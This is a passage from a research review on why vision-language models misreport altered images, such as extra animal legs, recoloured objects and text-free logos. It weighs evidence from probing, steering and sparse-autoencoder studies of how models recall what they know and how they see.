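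This is weaker evidence than the tests above because the models chose how long to reason. A model may reason longest about the pictures it finds hardest, so the difficulty of the pictures, rather than the extra reasoning, could explain the fall in accuracy. Comparing shorter and longer reasoning about the same picture would avoid this problem.

Wang and colleagues came closer to this by comparing models with and without extended reasoning across their five tasks. Reasoning improved the small version of Gemma 4 but did not consistently improve the 31-billion-parameter version. The reasoning and standard versions of Qwen3-VL performed about equally well at both sizes tested.

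### Tools and models trained to count

Vo and colleagues compared o4-mini without tools to o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could run code to inspect an image by cropping or enlarging it. On the largest version of each image, accuracy rose only from 23.2% without tools to 25.1% with them. The model used its tools on just 29.66% of questions, and it answered 52% of those correctly.

o4-mini may have chosen tools for questions where they were likely to help, so its higher score with them doesn't mean that using them every time would have doubled its accuracy. Its accuracy with tools also varied greatly by subject. On animals, it used tools for 40% of questions but got only 8% of those right. On logos, it used them for only 11% of questions, about 15 answers, and got 69% of those right.

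Moondream-2B and the two Molmo models, which are trained to point at objects, did better. They can mark each item before giving a total. They averaged 36.02% accuracy, about twice the average of the five main models, with a bias rate of 34.5%. Moondream-2B is far smaller than the leading models, so size is not the main factor here. But the three models were also trained differently from the main five, and they may have learned fewer facts about the subjects.

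The Molmo models don't always point, which allows a comparison within the same model. They pointed for 63% of questions beginning with "Count" but only 39% of those beginning with "How many". Their average accuracy was 45% with the first wording and 29% with the second. For the five main models, accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between the two wordings. A small change in the request can therefore affect accuracy a great deal if it leads the model to mark each part.

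When the Molmo models pointed, they answered correctly on 83% and 90% of the altered animals, compared with 46% and 49% overall. Pointing made almost no difference on logos, where their accuracy remained at about 20% and 9%. Their points may be less reliable on small or overlapping shapes, such as the Audi rings, or knowledge of the brand may affect where the models point.

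## Brand names reported in logos that contain no text

If a model is asked what text the Mercedes star shows and answers "Mercedes", the word didn't come from lettering in the picture, because the star has none. The name is right for the brand but wrong as an answer to the question. A study from October 2025 tested several leading VLMs for this error, which it called logo hallucination. The logo is unaltered, so the model can't have missed a change to it, whereas a model that gives the usual number of stripes for an altered Adidas logo may simply have missed one.

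### Symbols, hybrids and text

The logos came from *LogoDet-3K* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2020), a public collection built for training software to find logos in photographs. It has 158,652 images of 3,000 logos. It counts a brand's symbol and its written name as separate logos, such as the Lexus emblem and the word "Lexus".

In the logo study, two annotators sorted logos into pure symbols, pure text and hybrids of the two. The study scored models on reading pure text correctly and on not reporting non-existent text in symbols and hybrids. The models read at least 99.5% of the pure-text logos correctly, but they reported non-existent text in 53% to 66% of the pure symbols. Neither explicit instructions nor restrictions on what the models could write stopped the errors.

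The high score on pure text does not show that a model read the logos, because most of them spell the brand's name. A model that named the brand every time without reading anything would also do well on them, and badly on the symbols.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. The researchers built a harder set, Hard-60, from symbols in which at least one model had repeatedly reported text, so error rates on it are bound to be high. One of the six published examples is the logo of Michael Anthony's, a pizza restaurant. The annotators transcribed its name and called the letters legible, yet the paper's main text gives the same logo as an example of unreadable lettering. Another example is Ω, a Greek letter, which the annotators treated as containing no characters. A model could lose points for reading either one correctly. If the main set of symbols has many such cases, the published error rates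 are too high.

### Naming a brand and reading its name

"Adidas" is a good answer to "Which brand is this?" even when the picture shows only three stripes. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025), which tests whether image generators can avoid reproducing trademarks, relies on a VLM's ability to recognise brands without written names. It prompts the VLM to pick the best brand label using silhouette, colours and materials as well as logos and text.

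VLMs are often good at identifying brands in images. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), the Gemini and GPT models identified the brand in about 94% of website screenshots. Those pages contain plenty of text, though, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models recognise logos without text.

A model that has learned to name brands may treat a question about a logo's text as a question about which brand the logo belongs to. Shown the Mercedes star, it would then answer "Mercedes" without representing any letters in the picture. Alternatively, it may process the star as if the name were printed there. The logo study counts both as hallucination, but only the second is a failure of perception. Asking the model whether the logo has any letters and, if so, where they are could help to distinguish the two. A model that answers "no letters" but still gives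 "Mercedes" as the text has probably confused reading the logo with naming the brand.

### Nine distortions

The researchers also distorted the logos in nine ways: blurring, sharpening, colour inversion, two mirror flips, three rotations and occlusion. For occlusion, they placed up to three black rectangles over the logo, each no taller or wider than 30% of the image.

| Score after distortion | Range for the other eight | Occlusion |
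|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6–99.1% | 58.8% |
| o3 | 97.7–98.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 96.9–97.4% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 91.0–91.3% | 50.6% |

The overall scores in the paper, 91% to 99%, match the averages without occlusion. Including it lowers them to between 87% and 94%.

According to the paper's caption, these scores cover both reading accuracy and the avoidance of invented text. They must mostly reflect reading, since the models avoided inventing text for fewer than half of the undistorted symbols. The table therefore can't show which distortions made invented names more or less common, but the researchers report that none reliably eliminated them.

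One suggested explanation for the wrong names is that occlusion hides the parts of a logo that models use to identify the brand. A simpler explanation is that the rectangles cover letters the models would otherwise read. The drop in accuracy counts against the idea that the models only name brands and never read, because a model that recognised the brand from the rest of the logo could have filled in the missing letters. Covering only the lettering of a hybrid logo, or only its symbol, would show how much each contributes.

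The mirror-flip results are harder to interpret. o3 scored 98.1% on logos flipped left to right. It may read mirrored letters well, or it may recognise the brand and supply the name. Mirrored logos with invented names in similar lettering would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Misspelled words

Changing the letters is another way to test whether a model reads a word or supplies it. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) did this with signs and labels instead of logos. They generated 781 scenes that each contained a misspelled word, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin, and asked 15 models to read it. They sorted the answers by whether they gave the printed spelling, the normal spelling or something else. Their "rewriting rate" is the share of answers with the normal spelling, so it works like the bias rate.

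The rate ranged from 8% for a Gemini 3.1 Flash model to 59% for InternVL3-38B and averaged 26%. Four of the models were also tested with everything outside the word's outline turned grey and, separately, with an enlarged crop of the word.

| Rewriting rate | Full picture | Surroundings greyed out | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 11% | 6% |
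| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44% | 24% | 8% |

Greying out the surroundings keeps the letters the same size and in the same place. This is a cleaner test than removing the background in VLMBias, where the part to be counted could also become larger. The scene contributed to the errors, since hiding it cut the error rate by 7 to 20 points. For the Qwen model, cropping cut the rate by another 17 points, so the word's size and framing also mattered. The grey mask also removes clutter, which could itself reduce errors, but in a separate set of images with identical patches of text, changing only the surrounding scene still changed some answers.

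Blurring the word raised the average rewriting rate from 15% to 28% for the six closed models and from 34% to 43% for the nine open ones, as the evidence account of recall predicts. Cheng and colleagues also found more rewriting where the preference for the normal spelling was stronger. This is similar to what the strength account predicts, but the finding concerns ordinary words rather than brands, and a correlation doesn't show that the preference caused the errors.

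VLMs can avoid these errors. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, scrambled the inner letters of some words on pages of English text, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". Gemini 3 Flash restored none of the original words, and neither did the two traditional text-recognition programs. But olmOCR-2-7B, a VLM trained specifically to read documents, restored 59% of them. The researchers also examined Qwen3-VL-4B layer by layer and found that it restored a word only when its internal representation of the scrambled version stayed close to that of the original.

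### Removing part of the projector's output

*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes earlier work by Goh and colleagues, who found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and images of its written name. LLaVA-1.6 uses a version of CLIP as its vision encoder, so the encoder may produce similar vectors for the KFC emblem and the letters "KFC". If so, the language model could report the name without recalling a separate fact about the brand.

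The logo study looked for the source of the errors one step later, in LLaVA-1.6's projector, which converts the encoder's vectors into visual tokens. The researchers pooled the visual tokens of each logo into a single vector z and trained a probe to predict from it whether the model would invent text. The probe was a logistic regression:

P(invented text) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(b + w·z))).

Here b is a constant and w holds one weight for each dimension of z. Training made the probe sparse by pushing most of the weights to zero, so the remaining weights identified a small number of useful dimensions. The researchers then set the 32 most predictive dimensions of the projector's output to zero and asked the model about the logos again. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen dimensions.

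Removing the 32 predictive dimensions reduced the rate of invented text on pure symbols by 29.6 percentage points, while removing random dimensions changed it by less than one point. Removing the predictive dimensions also lowered accuracy on text logos by 3.2 points, which is small next to the benefit but not trivial. If accuracy started at 99.5%, the share of misread text logos would have risen from 0.5% to 3.7%.

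This is good evidence that the selected dimensions influence the errors, but removing random dimensions may be too weak a control. *Understanding the Visual Projection Space of Multimodal LLMs* found that the projected features of models including LLaVA lie in narrow, low-dimensional cones, so they vary much more in some directions than in others. Many randomly chosen dimensions may therefore carry little information about any image. A stricter control would remove dimensions that vary as much between logos as the selected ones but don't predict invented text.

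It also isn't clear what the 32 dimensions represent. They may help the model identify the brand, or they may signal that the picture contains writing. Asking the model to name the brand after the intervention would help distinguish these possibilities. If it could no longer name KFC, the intervention would have removed the invented text by impairing recognition. If it still could, recognition alone would not be enough to produce the error.

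The researchers also plotted the model's representations in two dimensions and found words such as "KFC" close to the visual tokens of logos without text. They take this as a sign that symbols trigger brand names by mistake. But a model that correctly recognises the KFC emblem would probably show the same closeness, so the plot doesn't distinguish recognition from misreading.

### Famous and obscure symbols

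Apart from a lucky guess, a model can answer "KFC" to a picture of the emblem only if it has learned to connect the two, so this kind of error requires some familiarity with the brand. The logo study does not test whether more familiarity leads to more errors, because it compares colours and shapes rather than famous and obscure brands.

The researchers suggest a link with fame. In all four models, circular logos had the most errors and irregular ones the fewest, and they propose that this is because many highly recognisable brands, such as Mercedes, use circles. However, the differences are very small, with every shape between 23% and 26%. There were four shapes, so these figures are probably each shape's share of all the errors, which would depend on how many logos of that shape were in the test. They can't be error rates for pure symbols, which were at least 53%.

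Even if 23% and 26% were error rates, a researcher would need about 3,200 logos of each shape for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them. That is more than the total number of logos in LogoDet-3K. The agreement between models adds little evidence if they were all tested on the same logos, because a few unusual circular ones could affect every model's result. The circular shape itself, rather than fame, could also explain a difference. A circle looks like the letter O, and many round emblems have a name around the edge, so a model might expect to find text there.

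A direct comparison would also need to count answers that give the brand's own name separately from other invented text. For a Hot Wheels logo, an annotator noted that models often gave the name of a well-known brand with a similar design. Models can therefore invent text for obscure symbols too, by giving famous names that don't belong to them. Suppose that a model invents text for 60 out of 100 famous symbols and 60 out of 100 obscure ones, but gives the brand's own name for 55 of the famous symbols and only 10 of the obscure ones. The model's knowledge of the brands clearly matters in this case, but the totals alone would not show it.

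In the formula for memorised answers, r × k × w, the first two factors merge for logos without text, because a model that recognises a symbol well enough to name the brand has already recalled the memorised answer. The last factor, w, is the chance that the model then reports the name as visible text. To test the strength account, a researcher could keep only the symbols whose brands a model names correctly when asked, and check whether it claims to see the names of famous brands more often than those of lesser-known ones.

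LogoDet-3K could supply some of the symbols, but it may include few obscure brands because it was built from the Forbes Global 2,000, a list of large companies, and other lists of famous logos. The number of images per logo varies widely, but it is a poor measure of fame because it depends on what search engines returned and how many images passed the checks. The dataset's 3,000 logos cover 2,864 brands, so at most 136 brands have more than one logo, which limits comparisons between a brand's symbol and its written name.

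*Logo-VGR* (2025) trains a model to match products to brands, using data in which the most common brands, such as Nike and Adidas, make up the vast majority. The paper tests the model on brands left out of that training, but they may still have appeared in the VLM's original training data. A researcher would therefore have to ask each model which of those brands' symbols it can name.

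## Familiar objects whose alterations are reported or encoded correctly

A model can correctly report a change to a familiar object even when it recognises the object and has learned how it usually looks. This is common with colour. Small open models usually answer "blue" when asked about a blue strawberry. But the leading models in VLMBias were right about only 2% of animals with an extra leg. If recognition alone produced the memorised answer, models should misreport both kinds of alteration about equally often.

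### Recoloured and resized objects

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduces Visual CounterFact, a dataset built from everyday objects with a typical colour or size. Some objects came from a study in which people listed the features of common things, and the researchers kept those for which at least 30% of people named a particular colour. To recolour an object, they chose a common colour that a VLM rated among the least likely for it, avoided close pairs such as red and orange, and changed the hue while keeping the texture and shading. To alter size, they paired objects whose real sizes differ by at least a factor of ten and drew the smaller one as the larger, for example a fly bigger than a strawberry. The dataset has 575 recoloured and 877 resized pictures, each with an unaltered counterpart.

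Three models with about seven billion parameters were asked both about the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") and about the world in general ("What color are most strawberries?").

| Correct answers | "This", unaltered | "This", altered | "Most", unaltered | "Most", altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, colour | 82% | 82% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen2-VL, colour | 85% | 84% | 87% | 47% |
| Janus-Pro, colour | 87% | 83% | 85% | 43% |
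| LLaVA-NeXT, size | 90% | 82% | 90% | 32% |
| Qwen2-VL, size | 98% | 94% | 97% | 23% |

Altering the picture lowered accuracy on the "this" questions by at most four points for colour and eight for size. Most errors about altered colours were disagreements over similar hues, such as gold and orange, not memorised answers. The questions named the object, such as a strawberry, so the models can't have been right about its colour just because they failed to recognise it.

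On the "most" questions, which asked about the usual colour or size, the models often made the opposite error and gave the one in the picture. Qwen2-VL was the best of the three at reporting altered sizes but did very badly when asked about usual ones, so it seems to have followed the picture almost regardless of the question.

These scores don't show that the models knew the objects' usual colours, because the models could have read those colours from the unaltered pictures. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* provides a better check, testing five models on 467 of the same recoloured objects. Its results on the models' internals can't show how common override is, because they cover only objects for which a model gives both the usual and the altered colour correctly (73 to 212 per model).

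The scores from before the filtering still allow a rough estimate. When shown an altered picture and asked for the object's usual colour, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly for 55.7% of the objects, or about 260, so it knew the usual colour of those objects. It also reported the altered colour correctly for 212 of them, or 82%. The same calculation gives 79% to 88% for the other four models. Even when the question named the object and the models knew its usual colour, they gave the memorised answer at most about a fifth of the time. In the formula r × k × w, w can therefore be 0.2 or lower when r and k are close to 1.

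### Unusual scenes

Models also tend to follow the picture when a whole scene is unusual. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) built the WHOOPS-AHA dataset from WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 implausible pictures, such as a wolf howling at the sun. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence ("The wolf is howling at the") and two lists of possible next words, one fitting common sense ("moon") and the other fitting the picture ("sun"). The researchers removed cases in which a model preferred the picture's word before seeing the picture, which left 436 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 432 for Gemma 3 12B.

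When the models were shown the picture, the common-sense word remained more likely than the word matching the picture in only 27% of cases for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma 3. In the wolf example, LLaVA-NeXT's probability of "moon" fell from 78% to 17%, while "sun" reached 26%.

The method may overstate how often models follow the picture. The researchers used the model's most likely word from each list, but they chose the common-sense word before showing the model the picture and the word matching the picture afterwards. A model that switched from "moon" to "night", another common-sense word, could therefore be counted as following the picture. An unfinished sentence also doesn't specify whether to describe the picture or the real world, so "moon" isn't necessarily a mistake.

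### Attention heads that favour memory or the picture

To find which parts of the model favoured each word, Ortu and colleagues converted each component's output at the last position directly into scores for the two words. In LLaVA-NeXT, attention layers tended to favour the picture's word and MLP layers the common-sense word, which fits the idea that MLPs supply many stored facts. Only a few attention heads consistently favoured either word, mostly in the last layers.

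Ortu and colleagues compared the 20 attention heads that most favoured common sense with the 20 that most favoured the picture. The picture-favouring heads directed about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with 28% for the common-sense heads and 22% for the average head. The researchers report that changing how much these heads attend to the image and the text can move answers towards either common sense or the picture.

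*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* tests whether such heads are necessary by removing them. It identifies 8 to 24 heads per model, out of 208 to 1,024, that help determine whether the model gives the usual or the visible colour. When the models were shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are, they correctly answered "red". Removing the heads changed 68% to 96% of such answers to the visible colour, but changed less than 8% of answers about the colour in the picture. The paper concludes that models follow the picture by default and need extra processing to answer from memory.

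A smaller test on unusual scenes from WHOOPS! gave a similar result. Removing the heads changed between 38% and 59% of answers based on memory and between 4% and 14% of those based on the picture. Each model had only 17 to 33 suitable scenes, though, and the difference was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

Most of the heads that mattered in the colour test influenced which information reached the later heads that wrote the answer, rather than adding the name of a colour themselves. Ortu and colleagues' method for finding heads would tend to miss the earlier heads, because it measures only what a head contributes directly to the answer.

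The claim that models follow the picture by default also depends partly on how the researchers selected the heads. In the main test, they selected heads that respond to the difference between a question about the picture and a question about the usual colour, which are likely to include heads that bring in stored knowledge. In a second test, they kept the question the same and selected heads that respond to the difference between the original and recoloured pictures. Removing these heads changed 41% of answers about the visible colour in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 32% in LLaVA-NeXT, but only 2% in the larger PaliGemma model.

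The paper counts a change in this test only when the model switches to the competing colour. This means that removing a few heads made Qwen2.5-VL-3B call many strawberries red that it had correctly called blue. If those heads carry colour information from the image, weakening the visual signal produced prior override, as the evidence account predicts.

### Recall without override

A model may recall the usual colour even when it reports the altered one. Golovanevsky and colleagues looked for signs of this by converting the vector at the last position into word probabilities after each layer. When they asked LLaVA-NeXT about "this" strawberry, the altered colour was more probable than the usual one by the middle layers, but the probability of the usual colour still rose slightly in later layers. When they asked about "most" strawberries, the usual colour often became more probable before the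 altered colour overtook it in the final layers.

One would expect this if recognition retrieves a stored fact that the picture then overrides. This is compatible with the gate account, provided the picture can still determine the answer.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* seems to report the opposite order, with visual information taking effect in earlier layers than stored knowledge. But its patching experiments use the same picture with different questions, so a patch in an early layer may transfer the request to describe the picture, and later layers may then look up the colour. The order in which patches take effect may therefore differ from the order in which the model retrieves the two colours.

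Golovanevsky and colleagues also tried to control which colour wins. They calculated the average difference between the vectors that the two questions produce at the last position:

v = average of (h for "this" − h for "most").

Adding v to the model's activations in selected layers steers it towards the picture, and subtracting v steers it towards memory. Averaged over the three models, steering towards the picture corrected 92.5% of the colour answers tested and 74.6% of the size answers. Steering towards memory corrected only 53% and 42%.

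They tested steering only on questions that the model had first answered incorrectly, so the results don't show how many correct answers it would make wrong. Not all of the initial errors were prior overrides, since many errors about altered colours involved similar hues. Even after a model has recognised an object, though, changing its activations can make it give the answer shown in the image instead of the memorised one.

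### Five attributes in one benchmark

The studies above mostly test attributes that models report well. Li and colleagues' benchmark, WhatIfVis, compares these with attributes that models report badly. Its 3,049 altered pictures cover colour, size, count, weight, and a mixed "spatial-temporal" group, which includes questions such as what surrounds the Eiffel Tower. The pictures for weight questions show a balance on which, for example, a pencil outweighs a basketball. The researchers tested six small models from three families.

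Each question comes with an instruction either to consider only the image or to ignore it. The researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the visible answer and the usual answer. Pair accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model prefers the right answer under both instructions. Choosing at random would score 25%, while a model that preferred the same answer whatever the instruction would score zero.

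The researchers also replaced each picture with a sentence that described the same alteration, such as an iceberg surrounding the Eiffel Tower.

| Attribute | Pair accuracy, picture | Pair accuracy, sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 33% | 49% |
| Spatial-temporal | 21% | 50% |
| Size | about 17% | about 28% |
| Count | 3% | 60% |
| Weight | 0.5% | 29% |

(The paper shows the size results only in a chart. The figures here follow from its overall averages, assuming that each attribute counts equally.)

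A model can score low on pair accuracy by ignoring either instruction. For colour and size, the models tended to follow the picture even when told to ignore it, as with the red watermelon. For count, weight and the spatial-temporal group, they tended to give the usual answer even when told to consider only the picture. Averaged over all attributes, they preferred the visible answer only 46% of the time when told to use the picture, and 31% of the time when told to ignore it.

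The Eiffel Tower is one of the few named entities in these studies, but Li and colleagues don't report landmarks separately, so the spatial-temporal results can't show whether the tower's fame makes a model more likely to say that a city surrounds it. The results do show that memorised answers aren't limited to small details, because the surroundings often fill much of a picture.

Training and steering both made the models more responsive. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,136 spatial-temporal examples, which raised average pair accuracy across the five attributes from 15% to 53%. Accuracy improved most on colour and spatial-temporal questions, less on count, and hardly at all on weight. Steering along a single learned direction raised the average to 38% without any instruction in the prompt, while steering along a random direction lowered it to 6%.

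### Why models misreport counts more than colours

The difference between colour and count appears even when the model and the type of subject are the same. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-32B answered correctly for 70% of animals with altered colours but only 4% of those with altered leg counts. The model's familiarity with animals is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since both sets of pictures showed them.

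This could be because models remember counts more strongly, since leg counts vary less than the colours of many objects. Visual CounterFact's 30% threshold also allowed some objects whose colour most people didn't mention.

But the sentence results in WhatIfVis are evidence against this explanation. If stored counts were especially hard to override, models should also have done poorly when a sentence stated a false count. Instead, their pair accuracy on count was 60%, the highest of the five attributes. A model can copy a number from a sentence, so this isn't a fair comparison of pictures and text, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Still, it shows that the models could answer with a count other than the usual one when they didn't have to work it out themselves.

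The visible answer is also easier to obtain for colour. Almost any patch of a blue strawberry is blue, so a model can get the colour from one patch and confirm it from many others. To count the legs of a five-legged puma, the model has to combine information from several patches, finding every leg and counting none twice. Weight is similarly hard because the model has to work out from the tilt of the balance which object is heavier. Size falls in between, since the model has to compare two objects, but both are usually clearly visible. The order of the picture results in WhatIfVis fits this explanation, although there are only five attributes and they come from different source datasets.

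The alterations also differ in size. Golovanevsky and colleagues chose colours that were unlikely for the object and easy to tell from the original, while most altered animals have only one extra leg. A strawberry in a slightly orange red might be a fairer match for a five-legged puma. A puma with only two legs would be further from the usual number and no harder to count. Testing both would show how much of the gap between colour and count comes from the size of the change.

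Finally, the formats give models different opportunities to inspect the picture. WhatIfVis supplies the start of the answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by", and allows no written reasoning. This hardly matters for colour, but it prevents a model from listing an animal's legs before it gives a number. Format can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning models in VLMBias also scored close to zero on animals.

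### Whether the altered count is encoded

A model that answers "four" may have failed to encode the extra leg, or may have encoded it and still given the wrong count. Vo and colleagues' probe of the vision encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy, which favours the second explanation.

The probe only had to separate two categories, so it could use any consistent difference between them without counting legs. That difference may have been the extra leg, but if the four-legged pictures had not been edited similarly, the probe might have detected signs of editing instead. Testing it on four-legged animals with a different edit, such as an extra spot, would help rule this out.

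This objection applies less to the pictures that Li and colleagues redrew from the last-layer vectors at the image positions. They trained the drawing network only on ordinary photographs, so it should not have added a fifth leg unless the vectors indicated one. Two people counted the legs in each drawing and found the altered number in 97.8% of drawings from Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5-4B and in 93.4% of those from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. All three models had scored near zero on the same pictures.

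The drawings preserved other attributes about as well. In samples of 50 pictures each, people gave the altered answer for 94% to 98% of the colour drawings, 92% to 98% of the size drawings and 92% to 94% of the weight drawings. The models' pair accuracy ranged from 0.5% for weight to 33% for colour. Lost image information is therefore unlikely to explain why models handle colour so much better than count or weight.

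However, the reconstructions don't show that the models had counted the legs, because people did the counting, as they could have from the original picture. The vectors preserved the animal's appearance, but that doesn't mean they contained the number five in a form the models could turn into an answer.

The model answers from the last position in the prompt and doesn't use the final-layer vectors at the image positions. Those vectors build on earlier layers, so information about the extra leg must have been present in earlier layers too, where the model could have used it. But that information may never have reached the last position.

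### Counts that are present but misaligned

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, looked at the last text position, where the answer begins. They tested two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models on four sets of 1,170 pictures, with one to nine simple objects in each picture. At every layer, they trained one kind of probe to predict the true number of objects and another to predict the number the model would give.

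Most types of probe identified the true count well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 80%. Probes that predicted the true count performed best in earlier layers than those that predicted the model's answer. The models themselves often did much worse. InternVL2-1B, for example, was right about only 24% to 30% of the pictures, depending on the set. The correct count was often available at the position where the model began its answer, yet the model gave another number.

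The researchers then asked whether the two kinds of probe relied on the same directions in the model's activations. They reduced each probe to its k main directions and measured how closely the two groups matched:

alignment = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) ÷ k.

Each ρ is a correlation between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the true count and the model's answer depend on more similar directions. The more flexible probes scored near 0, which means the directions were almost unrelated. The simple linear probes scored higher but still showed limited alignment.

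This suggests that the model stores the correct count in a form that is only loosely connected to its answer. But flexible probes might find different directions even when trained twice on the same numbers. Comparing two probes that both predict the true count would show how much of the mismatch comes from the probes.

As a causal test, the researchers took each picture that InternVL2-1B miscounted and moved the model's activations away from the direction for its wrong number and towards the direction for the correct one. On the set with the largest gain, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, while random directions lowered accuracy or left it about the same.

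The directions therefore influence the answer, but the researchers had to know the correct number to choose which way to push. The test doesn't show that the model could have used its own encoded count in the same way. Even with this help, the model was wrong on more than half of that set.

Detecting answers that are likely to be wrong can also improve accuracy. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained another probe to detect errors and asked the model to reconsider only when the probe flagged its answer. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average and by up to 15.6. In VLMBias, Vo and colleagues asked models to double-check every answer, and accuracy rose by less than three points, but the two studies used different models and pictures.

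Simple shapes have no usual number, so none of these results is evidence that memorised answers override what the model sees. The results show that a model can encode a count and still report it wrongly, even when no memorised answer conflicts with it. Some errors about altered animals may have the same cause, with memory affecting which wrong number the model gives.

### Decodable and usable information

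A probe can find a pattern that predicts the correct answer even if the model's later layers give that pattern little weight. Suppose that a = 1 represents "this is a puma", and that b is +1 for four legs and −1 for five. If the later layers calculate the lead of "four" over "five" as

lead = 2a + 0.1b,

the lead is 2.1 for an ordinary puma and 1.9 for one with five legs. With only these two answers available, the model gives "four" a probability of 89% for the ordinary puma and 87% for the altered one. A probe that reads b would be right every time, but the model would nearly always answer "four". The number of legs affects its answer, only far too little to change it.

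Information can also be unusable because attention doesn't carry it from the image positions to the last position, or because it is in the wrong form. For example, the vectors may encode where each leg is, but the model never counts the legs. A probe or a redrawn image can show that the information exists in all of these cases, so neither method can distinguish between them.

For animal legs, at least in the small models tested, these findings favour the version of the evidence account in which the detail is present but the model makes too little use of it. The visual signal may be clear at the image positions but weak where the model chooses its answer. In the earlier formula for w, e is the support that the visible number receives in that choice, so e can be low even when probe accuracy is high.

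A more direct test would combine the two approaches by training a probe for the true count on plain shapes, then applying it at the last position when a model is shown a five-legged puma. If the probe's output was "five" while the model answered "four", the model would have encoded the correct count but not used it in its answer. If the probe's output was "four", either the correct count never reached that position or a memorised count had already replaced it. Blocking the tokens that identify the puma, as Wang and colleagues did, could help separate those possibilities.

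The same problem affects comparisons between famous and obscure entities. Bias rates on altered animals are already so high that familiarity can add few memorised answers. With strongly altered colours, e may be so high that even a strong memory doesn't determine the answer. Colour is easier to adjust in small steps, so a researcher could shift a logo's colour gradually and record when each model stops reporting the usual one. If the strength account is right, this should take a larger shift for famous logos than for obscure ones whose usual colours the model can also name.

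## Internal signals for known and unknown entities in language models

In the gate account, recognising an entity switches recall on, so a model needs an internal signal that separates known entities from unknown ones. Researchers have found candidates for this signal in text-only models, and changing them has made models refuse questions about famous people and make up facts about people who don't exist. These experiments are the most direct causal tests of a gate so far, but they test whether a model answers or refuses, using prompts that don't contradict what the model has stored.

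### Splitting activations into directions

A model's vector for one token mixes many kinds of information. For the last token of "LeBron James", the vector may reflect that this is a name, a person and a basketball player, but usually no single number in it stands for any of these. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train separately to break such vectors into simpler parts. Its encoder converts a vector x into a much longer list of numbers, the latents:

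a = JumpReLU(x W + b)

W and b are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every latent below a learned threshold to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by multiplying each latent by a direction of its own and adding up the results:

x ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here c is a constant vector. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the number of nonzero latents, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from only a few latents. As a result, many latents respond to something people can identify. In an invented example, the vector for "LeBron James" might be c plus 20 times a "known entity" direction and 12 times a "basketball" direction, with every other latent at zero. Researchers choose these labels by looking at which texts activate each latent, so the labels are interpretations.

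To steer a model with a latent, a researcher adds a multiple of its direction to x.

### Finding the known and unknown latents

Ferrando and colleagues used existing SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from the Wikidata database and asked the models to complete facts about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels depend on what each model could answer, not on page views, although a model can sometimes guess a fact about an unfamiliar entity.

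They then recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name. The separation score of a "known" latent is

share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it,

and an "unknown" latent has the reverse. A latent that is active for 70% of known films and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.6 for films. To find general latents, the researchers took each latent's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the latent for which this was highest. They excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best latents were in the middle layers.

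The chosen "known" latent in the 2-billion-parameter model responds to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" one responds to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, the unknown latent was active for 53% and the known latent for 6%. The latents' activity was almost unrelated to how predictable each token was, so they don't simply detect unusual spellings or word combinations.

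The separation is good but far from perfect. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two latents on 800 held-out entities. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known entity and a randomly chosen unknown one are ranked correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The known latent scored 0.87 and the unknown latent 0.75.

### Steering towards refusal or invention

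Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in the base version of Gemma 2 and tested them on the chat version, which its developers had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They added the unknown direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The 2-billion-parameter model then refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities of all types. It also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown direction.

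Steering with the known direction had the opposite but weaker effect, reducing refusals slightly overall. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown without steering, but made up an answer with it. Results were similar but less pronounced in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, except that the known direction did not reduce refusals in Llama.

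These effects required large edits, about twice the length of the original vector. The outputs also became odd at high strengths. The unsteered model answered "Berlin, Germany" when asked where the obscure player Leo Barnhorst was born. Moderate steering made the model reply that it had no access to such information, but stronger steering made it call him a soccer player or produce broken text.

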